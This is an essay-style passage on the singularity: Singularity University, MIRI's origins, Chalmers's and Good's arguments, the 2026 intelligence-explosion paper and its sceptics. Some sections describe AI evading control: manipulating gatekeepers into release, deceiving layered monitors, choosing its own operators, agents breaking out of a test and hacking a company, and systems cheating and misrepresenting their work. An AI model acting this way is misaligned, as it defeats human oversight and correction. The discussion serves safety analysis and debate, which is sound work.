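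Some students gave "singularity" their own meaning. Yonatan Adiri, an adviser to Israel's president and a member of the first class, predicted that every graduate would soon have a "Singularity moment", meaning a chance to affect many people. His version involves no superhuman machines and nothing that would be hard to predict or reverse.

### What students heard about the risks of AI

There is little record of what lecturers said about AI escaping human control. An early outline of the policy, law and ethics track included preventing risks from "unfriendly AI", a term Yudkowsky's circle used for AI whose goals would harm people. The topic was part of a long list that also included cybercrime, police states, patent law and the revival of frozen bodies. It is unclear how much class time it got.

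Executives heard more about the risk of losing their businesses than about any other risk. The Daily Beast's *Singularity University, the Harvard of Silicon Valley* describes a mid-2010s programme that 98 executives from 44 countries had paid $14,000 each to attend. Diamandis told them that "everyone's core business will eventually go to zero" as AI took over medicine, law, finance and engineering. When they asked how people could stay relevant, he advised them to bring in half a dozen 23-year-olds. He also thought mass unemployment could lead to riots and wars if governments did not share out the gains, but he considered a good outcome more likely. According to the article, he and Kurzweil took Bostrom's catastrophe scenarios seriously, but it describes no lecture on how to prevent a catastrophe.

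On that occasion, Diamandis also predicted that self-driving cars would end all driving deaths within a decade. That decade is nearly over, and crashes still kill more than a million people a year.

Eklof's account of 2018 mentions AI taking over the world only briefly, in a list of frightening possibilities that he had no time to discuss. He was writing for his congregation and wanted to give them hope, so the lecturers may have said more about this than he passed on. He also reports the views of one guest, Suzanne Gildert, whose company Sanctuary AI builds humanoid robots. Gildert reasoned that AI will acquire human values if it learns in a humanlike body among humans, and expected such machines to be extremely compassionate. But a machine with a different kind of mind might learn to predict human feelings without caring about them.

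Jacobstein gave the fullest answer, in an interview with the technology magazine New Atlas at one of the school's conferences in New Zealand. He ruled out stopping AI development and proposed a series of safeguards:

- verification, which checks that the software meets its formal specification
- validity, which checks that the specification itself does not permit harmful behaviour
- security against hacking from inside or outside
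- control, through perhaps a dozen layered systems that could bring an AI back into line if everything else failed

This is sensible engineering, and the second item accounts for programs that meet their specification and still do harm. The dozen layers are less reassuring than they sound, because an AI capable enough to deceive one monitor might deceive all of them by the same method. Twelve layers would then protect people little better than one. If each layer instead failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all twelve would fail together only once in a trillion times.

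Jacobstein, like Kurzweil, pointed to antivirus software as proof that defenders can keep pace with attackers. He wanted companies to be accountable for what their AI systems do, but regulation was neither his first nor his second choice for controlling the risks, because lawyers write it slowly and often do not understand the technology. He also expected AI systems to pick up morality from the people around them, as children do. He did not discuss in the interview an AI that improves itself, the case that worried Good and Yudkowsky.

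### The Singularity Summit changes hands

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel had started in 2006. It bought the conference from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of self-improving AI, and also bought the institute's brand and web address, singularity.org. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since the institute was founded in 2000.

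The school wanted a larger Summit built around its own eight subjects, covering AI and robotics alongside energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. The institute put most of the money into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). It had just held a week-long mathematics workshop on Friendly AI and planned to spend much more of its budget on research. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explaining that the new name would prevent confusion with the school (MIRI, 2013).

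After the sale, "singularity" in the name of an organisation mostly meant fast technological change and how to profit from it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who feared an intelligence explosion, continued their work under a name that did not include the word. A newcomer who looked up the singularity in those years could easily have found the executive course first.

### A company for executives

The school began as a nonprofit. In 2012 it started converting to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and in 2013 the new company incorporated as Singularity Education Group. The investment firm WestRiver Group has been its lead investor since 2016, according to Singularity University's *Our Futuremakers*, and WestRiver's founder, Erik Anderson, is now the company's chairman and chief executive. A 2018 funding round raised $32 million.

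In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that faculty members were frustrated by the company's focus on profit and that Google had ended its annual grant. The magazine also reported allegations of sexual harassment, discrimination and theft.

Nikola Danaylov, who attended Singularity University in 2011, judged the school by its own standard in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, written under the pen name Socrates. He argued that an exponential organisation should achieve more with each extra dollar, as free services such as Wikipedia and Khan Academy do. Singularity University, he said, was getting less and less for its money and had succeeded mainly at raising more of it and spreading its own legend. The comparison is hard on a school that teaches in person, because every new class needs more lecturers and chairs, but the founders had invited it by talking about a billion people.

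The executive course is now the company's flagship. The next one runs for five days in May 2027 at a hotel in Mountain View, with 23 sessions and up to 120 participants. It costs $15,900 before travel and accommodation, or $3,180 a day, compared with about $400 a day for the summer course of 2009. The company also designs programmes for individual firms. Between 2024 and 2025 it organised or took part in summits in Spain, South Africa, Brazil and India. Kurzweil keeps the title of chancellor.

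The first day of the course still opens with an introduction to exponential growth, and another session covers technologies that might merge minds with machines. In several sessions on AI, participants learn how it works, how to deploy it and how to redesign jobs around it. In one workshop, they build a small AI system and then study the gap between what they intended and what they made. This exercise comes close to the alignment problem. The workshop's leader, Alix Rübsaam, heads the company's research and studies algorithmic bias, in which automated decisions treat some groups unfairly. None of the published session descriptions mentions an intelligence explosion or a loss of control over AI, although the heads of leading AI companies now discuss both in public.

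The company's magazine, Singularity Hub, publishes more varied views. The science and technology site was founded in 2008 and has belonged to the school since 2012. In August 2026 it ran a sceptical article on the intelligence explosion.

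## The warning: an intelligence explosion could put machines beyond human control

Some of the first people to imagine an intelligence explosion also feared it. In 1959 I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines might create a utopia or exterminate the human race. He concluded that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute collected this and other early warnings in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, had already said in 1951 that once machines could think, people should expect them to take control at some stage.

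### Good's condition

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Gizmodo has pointed out that writers who quote the paper often leave out its condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* both end their quotations just before this condition.

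The condition is nearly circular, because people are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it but can trust its answer only if it is already on their side. A hostile machine could give false instructions, and people might not be clever enough to notice.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how he thought the explosion would start. He proposed that engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, they could then build one with the potential of a human baby, and for a little more, one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

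He saw that such machines would have to be "properly 'motivated'", and he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This removes an obstacle to the explosion but leaves people with a selfish machine that keeps getting more capable.

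In 1970 Good explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who did not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, have them imprisoned or executed. It would not need force until that last step, as long as people followed its advice. Good therefore urged people to watch the motivation of machines as they watch that of politicians. He also called for an association to study the subject and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

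### From hastening the singularity to warning about it

The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, originally aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, according to its official history. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had described the technologies and actions needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to carry them out. He founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Between 2000 and 2003, according to MIRI's history, he realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to alignment. By its own account, it was the first organisation to treat alignment as a technical problem.

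Documents from those years suggest a more gradual change. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, gives the mission on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When the institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky announced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to implement the singularity directly, but he also mentioned research on "goal architectures for benevolence". In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document on how to give an AI good goals and keep them intact while it improves itself. The founders thus cared about an AI's goals from early on, but Yudkowsky only later came to see that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

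From 2006 to 2012 the institute organised the Singularity Summit, which had talks on AI, robotics, regenerative medicine and links between brains and computers. The Summit brought people who worried about superhuman AI together with people who wanted to build it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010. Chalmers spoke in 2009, and the invitation prompted him to write his paper on the singularity.

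MIRI has since become much more pessimistic. It now says that its efforts failed, that companies are on course to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone can align it, and that "the default outcome is human extinction". It wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem. MIRI's conclusion is far stronger than Chalmers's and depends on premises that are not in his argument.

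### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He argues as follows:

1. Barring defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same terms.
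4. So, barring defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Chalmers keeps this definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be true by definition.

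Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, deny that a simulated brain would really think. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, which is the right measure for questions of safety because an unconscious machine could do just as much damage. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. As of December 2026, that estimate looks too cautious.

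Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the AI. Some methods produce human-level intelligence but are hard to extend beyond it. Parents, for example, cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproduction. Similarly, simulating a brain more accurately only produces a better copy of the same brain. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Companies now build AI by machine learning, so this premise is easier to accept than when Chalmers wrote.

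The third premise is Good's explosion, and it relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers thinks the thesis plausible because even among humans, small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. One comparison between humans is weak evidence for a claim about a long series of machines, and the philosopher David Thorstad has since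 argued against the thesis.

Some critics deny that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers answers them with a version of the argument that needs only one self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability. If better programmers can create still better programmers, that ability will grow explosively, and so will any abilities that depend on it. He finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise in this way than the ability to be happy. This version matters for safety because a system could become superhuman at designing software or weapons while its judgement stayed ordinary.

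Chalmers thinks that if something prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation or a deliberate effort to stop it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not try to stop research that could lead to an intelligence explosion, since a foreign power might then produce one first.

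### From superintelligence to danger

None of the three premises implies that a superintelligence would harm anyone, and it might cure every disease. The warning depends on three further claims.

One argument for the warning is that goals need not improve with intelligence. Chalmers traces this to the philosopher David Hume, who held that a perfectly rational being could want anything at all. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral, and if he was right, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume. Good had applied the idea to machines when he wrote that people must give them the aim of serving humanity. In 2012 Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

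A system could endanger people without having a malicious goal. Chalmers imagines one that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he argues that people could not expect to survive alongside it in the long run. But the orthogonality thesis is only that such a system is possible. How likely developers are to build one depends on their methods, and training on human writing and human feedback does not select at random from all possible minds.

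Another claim is that power is useful for most goals. A machine built to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and it will prove none if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and protect itself, even though nobody gave it either aim. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and Bostrom generalised it in 2012. The idea had already appeared in Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a self-improving program spreads through computer networks, gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

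A system will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. A chess program cannot win if someone switches it off, but it never tries to prevent this because it evaluates only positions on the board. The argument applies to systems that understand their own situation, plan far ahead and pursue a goal strongly enough to override their other constraints. Companies are deliberately building the first two features because they want AI agents that can plan and act in the world. It is much less certain whether training also produces the third.

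The remaining claim is that people cannot correct mistakes once a system is far more capable than they are. Good's story about the off switch is an early version of this claim. In 1993, Vinge applied the same reasoning to confinement. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a prisoner has almost two years to prepare a reply while a master thinks for one minute. Vinge thought that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

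Chalmers examines confinement in more detail. He suggests creating AI in a virtual world and watching how it behaves before giving it any access to the real one. In the ideal case, which he calls the "leakproof singularity", nothing would get out, but then the AI would be useless. Observing the AI lets information out, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could choose its behaviour so that the observers would release it, for example by promising to save people who would otherwise die within days. The designers would therefore also have to keep information about humans from getting in, and even the design of the virtual world might reveal some.

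Yudkowsky tried to show the same weakness with a game in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. He played it twice in 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. These results are weak evidence about how a company would behave, because there were only two volunteers and they had nothing at stake. However, a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

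Chalmers concludes that confining a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, but that a virtual world could give people time to study the less capable systems that come before it. He also suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can examine each generation before allowing the next. Developers have mostly done the opposite of what he advised, training AI systems on huge collections of human writing, talking to them constantly and connecting them to the internet.

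Speed makes all three problems worse. Suppose a company needs six months to find and repair a fault in an AI system's goals. If each generation takes two years, the company can finish the repair well before the successor arrives. But if a new generation arrives every month, the fault may pass through six generations in that time, and the latest system may be good enough at deception to hide it. This is why the people who gave the warning were more alarmed by an intelligence explosion than by smooth progress on Kurzweil's curve.

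### Why researchers dropped the word

After Kurzweil's 2005 book, the word "singularity" made this danger harder to discuss. In *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a member of the institute's staff recalled a potential supporter who sent an AI researcher a summary of its mission. The researcher apparently stopped reading at the word and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, which the summary did not mention. A British friend avoided the word because people he knew thought the accelerating-change version "a bit mental". A journalist also confused the two ideas. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

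The staff member suggested several new names, including the I.J. Good Institute and the Center for AI Safety (which a different organisation now uses). Staff had therefore already raised the idea of a new name when the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University in 2012 and agreed to give up its old one. The institute chose the name MIRI after market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The name also suited the institute's new focus. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

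Philosophers moved in the same direction. Chalmers kept "singularity" in the title of his 2010 paper but used it only for an intelligence explosion, and in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries he treated the two terms as synonyms. Bostrom went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and dropped the word "singularity" because it had too many meanings and a utopian flavour. Brundage's (2015) review of the book summarised its subject as systems that vastly exceed human intelligence in virtually all areas, without mentioning curves or horizons.

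Yudkowsky used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2001 announcement, before its recent rise in popularity. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a colleague put it in the title of a report on AI systems that help build their successors. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, so a company can report progress towards it without predicting one.

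### The case restated in 2026

In September 2026, 22 researchers published a new version of the warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The group also includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Clark. Chalmers had defined the explosion by the level of intelligence that machines reach. The new paper defines it by its pace, years of advances in months or less, which researchers can try to measure while it is happening.

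The paper focuses on software, where the feedback loop has the shortest delays, and estimates how large a workforce of AI systems doing research could be. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, per day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's.

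The result also shows how hard supervision could become. If a company employed 5,000 human researchers and they did nothing but supervise, each would have to oversee about 4,000 AI researchers.

The paper predicts large benefits, such as medical cures that arrive years or decades earlier, and three risks. The first is that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. In computer security, attack and defence might both speed up, but in biology defence could fall behind. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The second risk is that people could lose control of the AI systems. The third is that whoever controls the most advanced systems could escape the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. A state might turn a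 modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Alignment would not remove this risk, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a dictator.

Automated research could weaken oversight. As people do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the expertise to repair them. AI systems could supervise other AI systems, but nobody knows how to make this reliable, and recent generations have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system that helps to build its successor could also pass on its own faults or add new ones. Other systems might get past the barriers around them, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers and form networks that people could not shut down. At the extreme,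 humanity could be marginalised or die out.

This case relies less on theory than the older one. AI systems already disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work some of the time, so Chan and colleagues do not have to show that most goals make power useful. Their case depends on such faults persisting in more capable systems and on people missing them. Some of the danger remains even if progress stays slow. If a company's staff stop reading research code, they will lose the skill to check it however fast AI advances, though slow progress would give them time to relearn it.

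The paper describes an intelligence explosion as possible on present evidence, including uncertain estimates of r, but says the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. Even a general superintelligence might not speed up technology very much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. AI could also help with safety research, and if its benefits spread quickly, that might keep any single actor from getting far enough ahead to escape the usual checks. The paper does not estimate the probability of losing control, and it acknowledges having no precise test for when an intelligence explosion has begun.

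## The sceptics' case

Unlike Chan and colleagues, sceptics think an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, though their reasons vary. Some argue that growth never keeps accelerating for long. Others doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, or expect institutions to slow its effects. Still others regard the singularity as a religious or political belief and ask why people hold it.

### Why growth might slow down

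David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the fullest attack on the growth assumptions. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he denies that they would then improve themselves until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

Thorstad begins with how much growth a singularity would require. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which real quantities rarely sustain. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Thorstad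 concludes that such an unusual claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. But how unusual the claim is depends on the version, since a thousandfold rise in intelligence is a much bolder prediction than ten years of AI progress in one year.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. AI systems doing research might cope better than people with a growing stock of knowledge, but Thorstad argues that the easy discoveries would still run out, because the difficulty lies in the problems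 themselves.

Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout those four decades, because companies added research effort faster than new ideas became harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research in general: progress can speed up even while each step takes more work. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in them also adds to the research labour. The pace of progress then depends on whether that labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this as a number, r, the returns to research effort. Fully automated research would accelerate if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Thorstad's examples of rising difficulty do not show that r is below 1.

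A process also can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous and leave the rest alone, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. Thorstad expects AI research to meet many such bottlenecks, since somebody has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. He is probably right, but a tenfold speed-up would still produce ten years of advances in about a year, which is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion.

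The most important bottleneck for software is the computing power needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats thinking and computing power as the two inputs to AI research. If they are complements, like cooks and ovens, adding millions of AI researchers to the same computers soon achieves little. If one can substitute for the other, better thinking can make up for fewer experiments and the loop can continue.

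Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calculates how much better thinking could help if each test takes a fixed time. Suppose a fraction f of the available ideas would work. A researcher spots a good one with probability b and otherwise picks at random, so the chance of testing an idea that works is

b + (1 − b) × f

If half of all ideas work, a perfect researcher (b = 1) is only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one (b = 0.1). If a tenth of them work, the perfect researcher is 5.3 times as fast, and the ratio never exceeds 10 however rare good ideas become. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect researcher needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

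The model leaves out much of what a superintelligence might do, such as inventing quicker tests or running thousands at once. The ceiling also depends on how badly the ordinary researcher chooses, and would be 1,000 at b = 0.001. Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work, and most AI research is digital. His argument is therefore stronger against the sudden arrival of nanotechnology than against an explosion in software.

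Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are hard to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers also accepts that growth must stop somewhere, but this does not show that it will stop near the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows at least human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses.

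The last reason for doubt is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that the intelligence of computers grew by as much.

The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the unit of measurement. Chess uses the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means that the stronger player is expected to score ten times as much as the weaker one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and the data give no reason to prefer either as a measure of intelligence. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. In 2025 the evaluation group METR offered a candidate, the length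 of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Task length is more relevant to automating research than transistor counts are, though neither is the same as intelligence.

### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from near the birth of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. These objections succeed against Chalmers's example, though the thesis could still be true for a limited period.

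Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* rests on a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is also twice as easy to improve. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

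Bostrom justified this assumption by supposing that computing capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant and that capacity is a poor stand-in for intelligence. This is his strongest objection to Bostrom, because once the growth in effort is counted, recalcitrance has been rising.

Bostrom also expects rapid gains from faster hardware, from better versions of the first simulated brain and from feeding a system more knowledge. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but sees no reason to think they would last long enough to produce a superintelligence. He doubts that even reading the whole Library of Congress would make a system superintelligent, since humanity already has that knowledge. Training on text has improved AI a great deal, but no system has become superintelligent this way.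 Thorstad thinks Bostrom's two other suggestions, a single clever software insight and a system that starts to improve itself, restate the conclusion.

### Would a smaller explosion be safe?

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought answer these criticisms in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. The distinction matters because many of Thorstad's arguments concern growth that continues for a very long time, but a few years of rapid progress might be enough for new systems to arrive faster than people can check them. They also present a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

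When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter attacked its assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. The commenter argued that identical copies do not bring the variety of ideas that new colleagues do. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher. A company has to settle for weaker candidates as it hires more people, but the thousandth copy of Ava is as good as the first. The commenter replied that a firm staffed by Avas would share all her blind spots. The disagreement matters for Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers, since those would be copies of a few models.

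Later reviews of the research partly support both sides. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports formal results suggesting that systems trained only on their own output get worse, and that limits on computing may prevent faster-than-exponential growth. It also finds that none of these results limits what AI systems could achieve by improving themselves under human direction, which is roughly how leading companies already work. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that self-improvement might not lead to an intelligence explosion, because a larger gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner.

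Thorstad thinks that without an intelligence explosion, people who fear an AI catastrophe have more to prove. Slower progress gives rivals and governments time to react, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world. A less powerful system may be unable to destroy humanity even if that is its goal. And if the danger is remote, later generations will know more about it and have more money to spend on it. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, he argues for working on poverty, disease and authoritarianism instead. But this last point depends on the explosion being far off as well as unlikely. Müller (2020) adds in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even a very improbable singularity can deserve discussion if enough is at stake.

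### Whether intelligence is one thing

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. In his account, a brain is good at particular problems, in a particular body and environment, and a human brain placed in an octopus would probably struggle to survive. Most of what makes a modern person capable is outside the brain, in language, books and other people, so an isolated machine could not make itself much more capable just by improving its own program. Chollet added that science already improves itself by producing better research tools and attracting ever more researchers, yet in his view it advances at a roughly steady rate.

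Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains evolved on the savannah yet took people to the Moon, so some minds can solve problems far beyond those of the environment that shaped them. A more recent reply is that AI systems have been trained on much of what humanity has written and can use human software and laboratories, so they don't start outside civilisation as Chollet's isolated machine does. His comparison with science is harder to dismiss, but science has always depended on human researchers, who take decades to train and cannot be copied.

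The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but his 2016 paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* gives further reasons to doubt a singularity. He distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. A system could be excellent at a task without getting any better at improving itself. He also sees nothing special about the human level that would make progress speed up sharply once machines pass it.

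Another of Walsh's arguments comes from the theory of computation. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work. A computer that can solve such a problem for 50 items in a day will manage only 51 if it becomes twice as fast, and about 60 if it becomes a thousand times faster. No amount of self-improvement removes this obstacle where it exists. However, engineers usually need a good answer rather than a perfect one, and approximate methods often find good answers quickly. A machine could also be far better than people at a problem without being able to solve it completely.

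### AI as a normal technology

A broader argument about society builds on Chollet's idea that capability depends on the surrounding world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without being anything like a new species. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation about how to treat it. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they propose replacing the slippery word "intelligence" with "capability" and "power". In their view, a highly capable system has only as much power as people and institutions give it.

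Some sceptics expect AI to change society in four stages. Companies develop more capable models, turn them into products, persuade people to try them and finally reorganise work around them. The last stage takes decades. When electricity came to factories, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the old layout, and gained little. They took about forty years to learn to move power to each machine and rearrange the whole building around the assembly line.

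The same reasoning led Narayanan and Kapoor to treat recursive self-improvement as a side issue. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they wrote that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so a better design cannot overcome them. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. Ten months later their position had shifted a little. *What will be left for us to work on?* was a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, in which Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and said people should take the possibility seriously.

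Narayanan objected above all to the assumption that self-improvement leads automatically to human-level AI and then to superintelligence. A company that announces "self-improving AI" could be describing achievements as different as a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the best, and one that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He also argued that superintelligence would not quickly cure cancer, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

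His best evidence comes from software. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, taking responsibility for it and making it run in customers' systems. Even if AI cut coding time to zero, the whole job would be only one and a half times as fast. His team also found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability, which includes giving the same result when they repeat a task, improved by only five to ten percentage points.

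He was less convincing on creativity. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. AI systems have since settled several famous open problems in mathematics. These results fit another of his claims, that AI does best where somebody can check the answer, but they also show how much original work can be checked.

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that people can already test. In 2025 they expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 and found a statistical tie. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly, and the professionals have lost the large lead they had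 in spring 2025.

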